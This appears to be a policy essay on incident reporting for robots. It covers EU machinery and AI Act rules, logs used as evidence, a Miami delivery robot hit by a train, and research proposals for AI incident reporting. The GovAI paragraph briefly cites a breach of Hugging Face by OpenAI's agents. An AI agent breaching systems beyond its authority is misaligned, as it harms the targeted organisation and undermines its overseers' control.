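
The move will give manufacturers one set of rules for a machine instead of two, and the Commission must keep the level of protection consistent with the AI Act. But the Commission does not have to carry over the Act's Article 26, which requires deployers to keep logs and to tell the manufacturer about serious incidents. The reporting duty matters because when a humanoid falls on someone in a warehouse, the warehouse company may be the only one that knows. Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, where the new requirements will go, does not look like a natural place for such a duty, because it is a list of design rules, with sections on subjects such as seats and lighting.

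The requirements will cover only high-risk AI. Broadly, this means AI that is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, where the product needs an outside assessment for health and safety reasons. Under the Omnibus, AI is a safety component if its failure would endanger people, but not if it serves only efficiency or convenience. Software that keeps a heavy humanoid upright should therefore qualify, while software that decides which crate to fetch next probably does not, even if it causes most of the halts.

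The logging duties for the home model are less clear. The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances that come under the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment. A humanoid with Wi-Fi is radio equipment, but lawyers may disagree about whether it is a household appliance like a washing machine. If it is, the two logging clauses do not apply to it. Radio equipment remains in section A of the AI Act, but an outside assessment that concerns only radio interference does not make a product's AI high-risk. The home robot could therefore be subject to weaker logging duties than the warehouse robot, even though the people around it have no training.

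The Omnibus also lets countries allow companies to test high-risk AI for machinery in real conditions, under rules that incorporate the AI Act's safeguards for such tests, including a duty to report serious incidents. In a country that allows these tests, the manufacturer might therefore have to report an accident with a prototype in 2027 but not the same accident with the finished robot.

### Which halts would be serious incidents

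Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so there is probably little or nothing to report under it before then.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) is the best available indication of what the machinery requirement will look like. The public could comment on it until 7 November 2025, according to the Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but the Commission does not seem to have published one. The draft is out of date on machinery, which it still lists among the products to which Article 73 applies directly.

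A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The draft lists "temporary system downtime" as an example of an incident or malfunction, so a halt can easily count as one. A halt becomes reportable only if it leads to one of the four outcomes. Disruption of infrastructure must also be irreversible, such as the loss of a substation that would take years to replace. A one-day blockage of a railway junction by a fleet of robots would not qualify.

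The draft sets a lower threshold for injuries than OSHA, the US workplace regulator. A temporary impairment of a body function can be serious harm, so a broken wrist should count even if the hospital sends the worker home the same day. Property damage is serious if the object can no longer serve its purpose, and the damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price, or €1,000 for a pallet truck that cost €20,000.

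Harm can also be indirect, as when the humanoid halts in a doorway during a fire and someone is badly burned because they cannot get out. The test is whether the harm would probably have occurred without the malfunction. But the draft excludes harm that results from unexpected use or unexpected user errors, so the manufacturer might argue that sending the robot through that doorway was such a use or error.

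The provider must report immediately, and no later than 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, which harms people's shared interests in several countries. The provider may send an incomplete report first. These limits are much longer than the eight hours American employers have to report a death.

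The provider must then investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The European Commission counts software updates and changes to log files as such alterations. Such a rule would not have protected the database that staff deleted on the Cambrian railway line, because nobody was hurt and the event would not have been a serious incident. Once the provider has informed the authorities, it may alter the system without waiting for their permission.

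The draft does not provide for a public database. Reports go to the national authorities, which must pass them to the Commission immediately. Researchers could not use these reports to compare how often different humanoids fall, and the reports would not include falls that hurt nobody.

### One event, several reports

An accident can fall under several laws. If the warehouse model breaks someone's wrist in September 2028, the manufacturer will probably have to report it under the new machinery requirements, and national law may require the employer to report it as a workplace accident. If an attacker caused the fall by tampering with the robot's software, the manufacturer may also have to report it under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. If the attacker copied camera images of the staff, data protection law may require another report.

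Cybersecurity law may also be the only law that makes a halt without injury reportable. The NIS2 Directive applies to organisations in important sectors, including courier services. They must report an incident that has severely disrupted their services or could do so, and a loss of availability can count as an incident. Suppose a faulty update stops all 60 humanoids in a courier company's main warehouse and parcels pile up across the region. The company might have to report the halt as a computer failure, even though no product safety law required a report. It would then send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report a month after that.

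These reports would come from different organisations and go to different authorities. The courier company knows how many robots stopped and for how long, while the manufacturer knows what was in the update. In its draft, the European Commission acknowledges that a provider may have to report one incident under two laws, and promises to explain later how the duties fit together. Putting the machinery requirements into one law should remove some of the duplication. A shared reference number for each event would be a small addition that would let the authorities match the remaining reports.

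### Logs as evidence and candid reporting

The required period for keeping logs can end while an injured person still has time to sue. Suppose the warehouse model halts in mid-step on 10 March 2029 and falls on a worker. The Machinery Regulation requires the data on its safety decisions to be kept until 10 March 2030. Under the Product Liability Directive, the worker generally has three years to sue, counted from when she knows or should know about the injury, the defect and who is responsible. She could still sue in 2032, two years after the data may have been deleted. The AI Act's minimum retention period is even shorter, at six months.

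A court can order a manufacturer to disclose only the evidence it has, and a manufacturer that deleted its data on schedule may not have withheld anything. The worker could still try to rely on the directive's other presumptions, for example if technical complexity makes her case excessively difficult to prove. Her lawyer would be safer requesting the data in writing within the first year. It would be better still if the law required manufacturers to keep the data from any halt that injured someone until the deadline for claims had passed.

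The logging clauses may cause another dispute because they require both records "exclusively" to demonstrate that the machine meets the safety requirements, when a national authority makes a reasoned request. A manufacturer might argue that "exclusively" bars it from using the data for anything else or giving them to an injured worker. The word more likely limits only what authorities can demand under these clauses, and does not prevent a court from ordering disclosure under another law. Otherwise, a rule about safety records would defeat the directive in the cases where logs matter most. The question will remain uncertain until a court decides it.

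The prospect of disclosure may also affect what manufacturers record. A company that logs more than the minimum creates more evidence that an injured person can use against it. But a detailed log can also help clear the company, as it could for the driverless shuttle in Las Vegas. A company that expects its robots to behave well has less reason to fear a full record. A company with no record may be unable to rebut a presumption that its robot was defective.

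Fear of liability is more likely to affect people's statements than machine data. The manufacturer's engineers have to investigate a serious incident, and what they write may become evidence in a claim for damages. An engineer who suspects that the company knew about the problem may therefore mention it by telephone rather than in writing. Aviation's just culture is meant to prevent this silence, but Article 73 does not give comparable protection to people who explain what went wrong.

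A reasonable compromise would be to give courts the machine's data and protect what employees tell safety investigators. The protection would have to exclude facts that exist independently of the investigation, or a company could hide a known fault by mentioning it in an interview. Injured people would still lose some evidence that might have helped them. The Commission could hardly introduce this protection through a list of design requirements for machines, so Parliament and the Council would have to pass a separate law.

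## One stopped delivery robot under each set of rules, and proposals for robots

On 15 January 2026, a delivery robot stopped on a level crossing in Miami and stayed there for about 15 minutes until a passenger train destroyed it. The rules described so far are for aircraft, trains, cars, medical devices and industrial machines. A small robot that carries meals along the pavement fits none of them well, so this halt is useful for comparing them.

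### Fifteen minutes on the crossing

Guillermo Dapelo was walking his dogs at about 8 pm when he saw the robot on the tracks. It belonged to Coco Robotics, which makes deliveries for restaurants and for apps such as Uber Eats. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Caught on camera* (2026), Dapelo said that an Uber Eats delivery driver had phoned the company to report the robot's location. Within minutes, a train run by the Florida passenger railway Brightline hit the robot, and Dapelo filmed the collision. Nobody was injured.

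Carl Hansen, a vice president at Coco, blamed "a rare hardware failure" in a statement to Fox Business' *SEE IT* (2026). He said that the robot was not making a delivery, that human "safety pilots" monitor Coco's robots in real time, and that the robots crossed the same tracks several times a day. The company was reviewing the incident.

A hardware failure could be a flat battery, a broken wheel motor or a dead computer, and each would need a different fix. Coco's statement also left out when the safety pilot noticed the halt, whether anyone tried to move the robot remotely, and whether anyone phoned the railway. If a pilot was watching in real time, Coco may have known about the halt well before the delivery driver called.

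Companies sometimes voluntarily disclose more, including the cause of a crash. After two delivery robots crashed into bus shelters in March, Serve Robotics said three sensors in its robot had failed at once. Coco said a remote operator had steered its robot through the other shelter, whose glass was hard to detect in dull light (GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*).

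It is unclear whether trains hit one delivery robot or two in January. *Delivery robot hit by Brightline train after getting stuck on tracks* (Knese, 2026) describes an event very similar to the Miami collision but places it in Fort Lauderdale on a Friday, while the Miami collision happened on a Thursday. Knese may have had the wrong day and city, or a train may have hit a second robot.

### What somebody had to report

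The clearest duty to report fell on Brightline. *Primary groups of accidents/incidents*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires American railways to report every collision at a level crossing to the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the railway safety regulator, however slight the damage. The FRA's *Accident/Incident Definitions* include collisions with anyone or anything using a crossing's pavements and walkways. A related set of rules on eCFR includes all forms of surface transport, motorised or not, so a delivery robot should qualify. According to FindLaw, railways must report within 30 days of the end of the month of the collision, so this report was due by 2 March.

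The form was poorly suited to a robot. In the version in the Federal Railroad Administration's *Highway-Rail Grade Crossing Accident/Incident Report* (2021), Brightline could have entered the robot as "other" and its position as "stalled or stuck on crossing". The form has fields for the driver's age and gender and whether the driver was in the vehicle, but none for a person monitoring it remotely, why the robot stopped, or how long it had been there. Brightline could have added a narrative, but a railway knows little about the electronics of another company's robot.

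The Federal Railroad Administration treats these reports as public records and publishes them in its dataset *Highway-Rail Grade Crossing Incident Data (Form 57)*. A correct entry would give the time and place, which should also make clear whether there were one or two collisions.

Brightline also had to phone in the most serious accidents for the NTSB. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification of railroad accidents* (2014) sets a deadline of two hours if, for example, a passenger dies or the railway evacuates a passenger train. The deadline is four hours if damage to a passenger train and other property reaches $25,000 (FindLaw). Press accounts mention no evacuation, so the collision probably did not require a call, but they also give no repair cost, and damage of $25,000 or more would have required one.

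Jimmy Patronis, a Florida congressman, wrote to the NTSB on 28 January to ask whether the collision had triggered its reporting rules and to request a copy of any report (Patronis, 2026). He also asked what investigation the board planned. The magazine *Trains* asked the board a similar question, according to Lassen's *Congressman wants answers on train-vs.-delivery-robot incident* (2026). The NTSB had not released any findings when Mid Bay News covered the letter in *Powerful Oversight Requested After Brightline Train Slams Into Robot* (2026).

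Coco knew the most about the robot but may not have had to report anything. Florida's main rules for such robots, in the Florida Senate's *Personal delivery devices and mobile carriers* (2025), require the operator to actively control or monitor the robot and carry at least $100,000 of liability insurance. The robot must have brakes and a plate with the operator's contact details. That section of the law does not require operators to report incidents. Under a separate definition from the Florida Senate, a delivery robot is not a vehicle unless a law expressly makes it one, so the usual duties to report vehicle accidents may not apply either. Uber told The Daily Beast that it neither owns nor operates delivery robots.

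Two public databases recorded the event from press coverage. One entry is the OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robot Destroyed by Train After Malfunction in Miami* (2026). The other, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1440* (2026), is dated 4 April and is based on two news stories. Its automatic classification lists AI as the main cause, although the same page quotes Coco's statement about hardware. A count of AI failures based on that field would probably include this one by mistake.

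### The phone call that could have stopped the train

A report due in March would have come too late to help in January, but a phone call could have helped. American railways must run a free telephone line, with the number posted at the crossing, for the public to report hazards at level crossings, including a disabled vehicle or other obstruction on the tracks. Under eCFR's *Emergency Notification Systems for Telephonic Reporting of Unsafe Conditions* (2012), a railway that receives such a call must promptly contact every train authorised to use the crossing, then the police, and then have the obstruction removed. It must keep records of the call for at least a year, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2012).

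If somebody had called that number five minutes after the robot stopped, Brightline would have had about ten minutes to reach the driver. A train travelling at 60 miles per hour covers ten miles in that time, far more than it needs to stop.

The delivery driver phoned Coco, presumably using the details on the robot. That was sensible, but Coco cannot stop a train. These rules impose duties on the railway and do not require a robot's operator to pass on a warning. A state could fix this cheaply by requiring operators to phone the crossing's number as soon as they learn a robot has halted there. The call record, the robot's log and the time of the collision would then show how quickly everyone acted.

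### The same halt under the other rules

The table compares two versions of the Miami halt. In the first, Coco's staff fetch the robot after 15 minutes and no train comes. In the second, a train hits it. The table treats every set of rules except the railway rules as if it covered delivery robots, though most do not.

| Rules | Reporting threshold | Report if staff fetch it / if the train hits it | Deadline | Data kept | Confidentiality | Investigator |
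|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US railways | Any collision at a crossing | No / Yes | 30 days after the month ends | Train data for 48 hours; hazard calls for a year | Public | NTSB, if it chooses |
| British railways | Listed events, and near misses that could easily have been fatal | Perhaps / Probably | Immediately for the worst near misses | Train recorder data | Investigation reports are public; some evidence is protected | Independent rail branch |
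| European aviation | Listed events and anything that could endanger someone | Yes / Yes | 72 hours to the employer, 72 more to the authority | 25 hours of flight data | Closed to the public | The company; an independent body for serious cases |
| US crash order for automated vehicles | A crash with the system on in the last 30 seconds | No / Depends on the fault | Five days, or the 15th of the next month | No set period; the report lists what exists | Public, except three items | NHTSA, the vehicle regulator |
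| California utilities commission | A stop of two minutes or more that needs outside help | Yes / Yes | Quarterly | Details of each stop | In dispute | The commission can put questions |
| California DMV | A stop in a traffic lane that needs retrieval | Yes / Yes, but only if it stood in a lane | Quarterly | 30 seconds before a collision, for three years | Trade secrets protected | The DMV can demand data |
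| UN rules for driverless vehicles, expected in 2027 | Safety-relevant occurrences | Probably / Yes | Short-term and periodic reports | Images from seven seconds either side of a trigger | Reports go to authorities | The manufacturer |
| US medical devices | A malfunction likely to cause serious injury if repeated | Probably / Probably | 30 days | The maker's findings, in the report | Public | The manufacturer |
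| US workplaces | Death, admission to hospital, amputation or loss of an eye | No / No | Eight or 24 hours | None required from the robot | Injury data published | OSHA, the workplace regulator |
| EU rules on AI incidents, from August 2028, going by the 2025 draft | Death or serious harm to health, property or rights | No / Unclear | 15 days, or less for the worst cases | Logs for at least six months | Reports go to authorities | The manufacturer |

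The robot does the same thing in both versions, and the outcome depends only on when a train comes. If a company's robots stopped on the tracks ten times and a train hit one of them once, the company would file one report under a collision rule and ten under a rule based on danger. The nine halts without a collision might all have involved the same faulty part. Aviation and medical device rules would give an authority a better chance of learning about the fault before the tenth halt.

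The result under the federal crash order is stranger because the order covers only crashes in which the automated system was running within 30 seconds of the impact. The Miami robot stopped about 15 minutes before the train came. If the hardware failure shut the system down at once, the crash would not have to be reported, even though a less serious fault that left the software running until the impact would require a report. A rule for delivery robots should measure its time limit from the halt instead of the impact.

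Most of these rules should also give more weight to location. California's immobilization report has a field for a car stopped on rail tracks, which a regulator would want to know here, but the report covers only halts in a traffic lane. If the robot had stopped a metre to the side, where the pavement crosses the rails, the halt would not count, although a train would still hit the robot. The robot was a total loss, but the European draft does not make clear whether a company must report the destruction of its own machine as serious harm.

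Perhaps the most important difference is who has to explain the halt. A medical device manufacturer must investigate a reportable malfunction and evaluate its cause. In Miami, the party with a clear duty to report was the railway, Brightline, which had no access to the robot's data and no reason to know which part had failed. A second report from Coco would have been far more useful than a longer form for Brightline.

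After an incident, an operator should save the robot's data immediately, even if it has weeks to write the report. In August 2026 the FRA gave railways 15 calendar days instead of seven working days to complete certain internal accident records. Unions objected that memories would fade, and the FRA replied that about an extra week would make little difference and would help railways gather medical records and cost estimates (Federal Railroad Administration's *Miscellaneous Amendments to FRA’s Accident Reporting Regulations* (2026)). The FRA may be right about people's memories, but a robot's recorder may overwrite the event completely within days.

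A train that hits a robot can also destroy its recorder. The Miami robot had some kind of link to its safety pilots, and 15 minutes would have been plenty of time to send a short log to Coco, unless the failure had cut the power or the radio. For a machine this small, copying the log elsewhere is probably more practical than an armoured case.

### Proposals written for AI in general

Several researchers have proposed reporting systems that could fill these gaps, but most were thinking of software. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends combining three kinds of report. Companies would have to report certain incidents, individuals and groups could report others voluntarily, and members of the public and journalists could submit what they had seen.

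The Miami case suggests why all three would help, since each source has information that the others lack or might prefer to leave out. Coco could report which part failed. A safety pilot or technician might voluntarily add that the same alarm had appeared the week before. Dapelo and the delivery driver could say how long the robot stood there.

Dixon and Frase found only two organisations actively collecting AI incidents of all kinds, both from public submissions of media reports. The two used different categories, which made their entries hard to compare. Voluntary reporting in American healthcare had similar problems: some incidents were missing, and the data did not match. Dixon and Frase therefore want a single authority to define a minimum set of standard fields, which agencies could adapt to their own sectors. They also recommend automatic data collection and an independent investigation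 agency.

They left the exact fields to a later paper. For a robot, a minimum set could be the time and place of the halt, its trigger and duration, the software version, who was told and when, and how the robot got moving again. The definition of an incident would also need to change. Dixon and Frase describe an AI incident as harm directly linked to the behaviour of an AI system. A halt caused by a broken wheel motor might not qualify, and a robot that staff fetched before the train arrived would have harmed nobody. Since the cause is often unknown when a report is due, a rule for robots should cover dangerous halts whether or not AI caused them.

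Wei and Heim (2025) offer a framework for such choices in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. They studied reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. From this and the literature, they derived seven dimensions of a reporting system. The last column below applies these dimensions to delivery robots as an illustration and is not Wei and Heim's proposal.

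| Dimension | Options | A possible choice for delivery robots |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning about safety, or accountability for harm | Accountability for company reports, with a separate channel for learning |
| Who reports to whom | Companies, employees, users, victims, third parties, governments | The operator reports to a state transport agency; staff and the public have their own channels |
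| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety, whatever the technical cause |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Near misses and harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for halts in dangerous places |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Open for companies, confidential for staff |
| What happens afterwards | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Publish the basic facts, and audit operators with repeated halts |

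The stages in the fourth dimension are easy to recognise in the Miami case. A part that is about to fail is a hazard. The robot creates a dangerous situation when it drives onto a crossing with that part. A halt that ends before the train arrives is a near miss, and the collision is a harm event. Wei and Heim count both near misses and harm events as incidents.

Wei and Heim's strongest argument, on the first dimension, is that learning and accountability often require opposite designs, because people who expect a fine are less willing to volunteer their mistakes. They found that systems with both goals are rare, and suggest creating separate ones. A state could fine Coco for hiding a halt, while a different body with no power to punish anyone received confidential accounts from Coco's safety pilots. The American system for aircraft pilots already works roughly this way.

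Using several reporting channels also fills in missing details. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reached the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7%. A delivery robot has fewer professional witnesses than an airliner, so reports from passers-by might contribute more, though they would need more checking.

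GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, argues for independent investigation. The brief covers the most advanced AI models and responds to incidents such as a breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reports. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but EU rules do not require an outside investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

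The brief recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It also recommends specifying which data developers must preserve, trying out legal protection for candid early reports, and checking that developers carry out their planned repairs. These recommendations would transfer fairly easily to robots. The brief also calls for better attribution of actions to AI agents, which for a robot would mean recording whether its software, a remote operator or a bystander moved it.

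In Miami, Coco reviewed its robot's failure itself, and no published finding explains which part broke or what the company changed. Independently investigating every stranded delivery robot would waste money. A halt in front of a passenger train is a better candidate for investigation, especially if the operator has had similar halts. Investigators would need some knowledge of robots, and the framework that Winfield and his colleagues developed for robot accidents would be a more direct starting point than one for chatbots.

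### China's planned standards and the American bills

China is preparing rules specifically for humanoid robots. On 2 December 2026, the industry ministry announced a consultation on a planned mandatory national standard for their ethical design, according to the state news agency Xinhua (2026). The consultation runs from 3 to 9 December and also covers eight other planned mandatory standards, including ones for electrical and mechanical safety.

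Xinhua's summary mentions tracing responsibility and giving each robot a unique code that nobody can alter, but not an event recorder, a halt log or a duty to report incidents. The code would identify the robot but not show what it did. The requirement to trace responsibility could lead to a recorder once the drafters write the detailed text, and so could the separate safety standards.

Some of the planned privacy rules could hinder an investigation. The ethics standard would require manufacturers to delete data after a limited time and to destroy a robot's data irreversibly when the robot is scrapped. Both requirements are reasonable for a machine that has filmed someone's home. But a robot wrecked in an accident is likely to be scrapped soon afterwards, so the standard should exempt data from the accident until investigators have copied them.

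There is already some need for such data. In August 2026, humanoids lost control, hit barriers and in one case broke at the waist during preparations for robot events in Beijing. The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026) compiled these cases from media reports, as it did the Miami collision. The Chinese standards would not apply to the Miami robot, because they cover only humanoids.

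The American bills that Wei and Heim list cover AI in general, not robots specifically. The bills in Congress include proposals for voluntary reporting systems at the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. Wei and Heim also list bills in California and New York to require reports of certain AI incidents. Both states have since passed them into law, but the laws apply to developers of the most advanced AI models, not to operators of delivery robots. A robot bill could borrow from these laws, but it would also have to require physical facts, such as where the robot stood and whether it still had power. Patronis asked the NTSB what Congress could do to help. The most direct answer would be to require robot operators to report halts on railway crossings.

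### Objections

Small manufacturers may worry about how long reporting would take. The FRA estimates that its crossing form takes two hours on average, including finding and checking the data. If a company had 50 robots and staff had to fetch each one once a month, reports of that length would take 100 hours a month, more than half of one employee's time. If the robot's log filled in most of the fields and a person needed only five minutes to check each report, the total would be about four hours.

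A higher threshold would reduce the work further. If only two of those 50 halts were on tracks, in traffic or in the way of emergency services, even the long form would take only four hours in total. Florida already expects operators to monitor their robots, so someone should know when one halts. Companies would still bear the cost of building a suitable log, and a free standard format would help small companies more than large ones. Exempting small companies makes less sense, because a robot stopped on the tracks obstructs a train regardless of the size of the company that made it.

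Companies also worry about trade secrets, but most of the important facts are already public, since anyone at the crossing could see where the robot was and how long it stood there. The cause is more sensitive, but Coco and Serve explained their bus shelter crashes in a sentence or two without revealing their designs. An authority could publish similar descriptions and keep software details confidential.

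Companies may be more afraid of lawsuits than of competitors. Reports of American railway crossing accidents are public, but federal law bars anyone from using them in a suit for damages over the accident. Aviation protects candour mainly by keeping reports closed. A rule like the railway one could work well for robots if it protected only the report and left the log available to injured people.

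The complaint about trivial reports is serious, because delivery robots get stuck on kerbs and block pavements, and an official who receives thousands of such reports may miss the one about a robot stopped on a railway crossing. But a company does not need to describe every halt separately. It could phone immediately about a halt on a crossing, report other dangerous halts individually within days, and give a monthly total for the rest, along with the distance its robots travelled. It would keep the details of routine halts in its own log in case a pattern emerged. The authority should be able to request that log, because a halt that looks routine can still lead to an injury if someone falls over the robot in the dark.

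The hardest objection to answer is that counting halts may reward robots that fail to stop. A manufacturer that wants a low figure could let its robots pass closer to people, or restart them before anyone has checked the surroundings. If one model halts 40 times per 1,000 kilometres and never touches anyone, while another halts ten times and bumps into three people, a ranking by halts alone would put the second model first, even though it is more dangerous.

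Regulators can reduce this incentive by also collecting reports of contact with people, near misses and premature restarts, and by not counting a successful protective stop as a failure. They should also penalise companies for concealing halts rather than for having them. These measures would not remove the incentive entirely, because a bump that injures nobody is easier to hide than a robot standing in the street. Mandatory reports could therefore concentrate on where robots stop. An operator can reduce halts on railway crossings by choosing another route or having the robot check its battery and motors before it crosses, and neither makes the robot less cautious around people.
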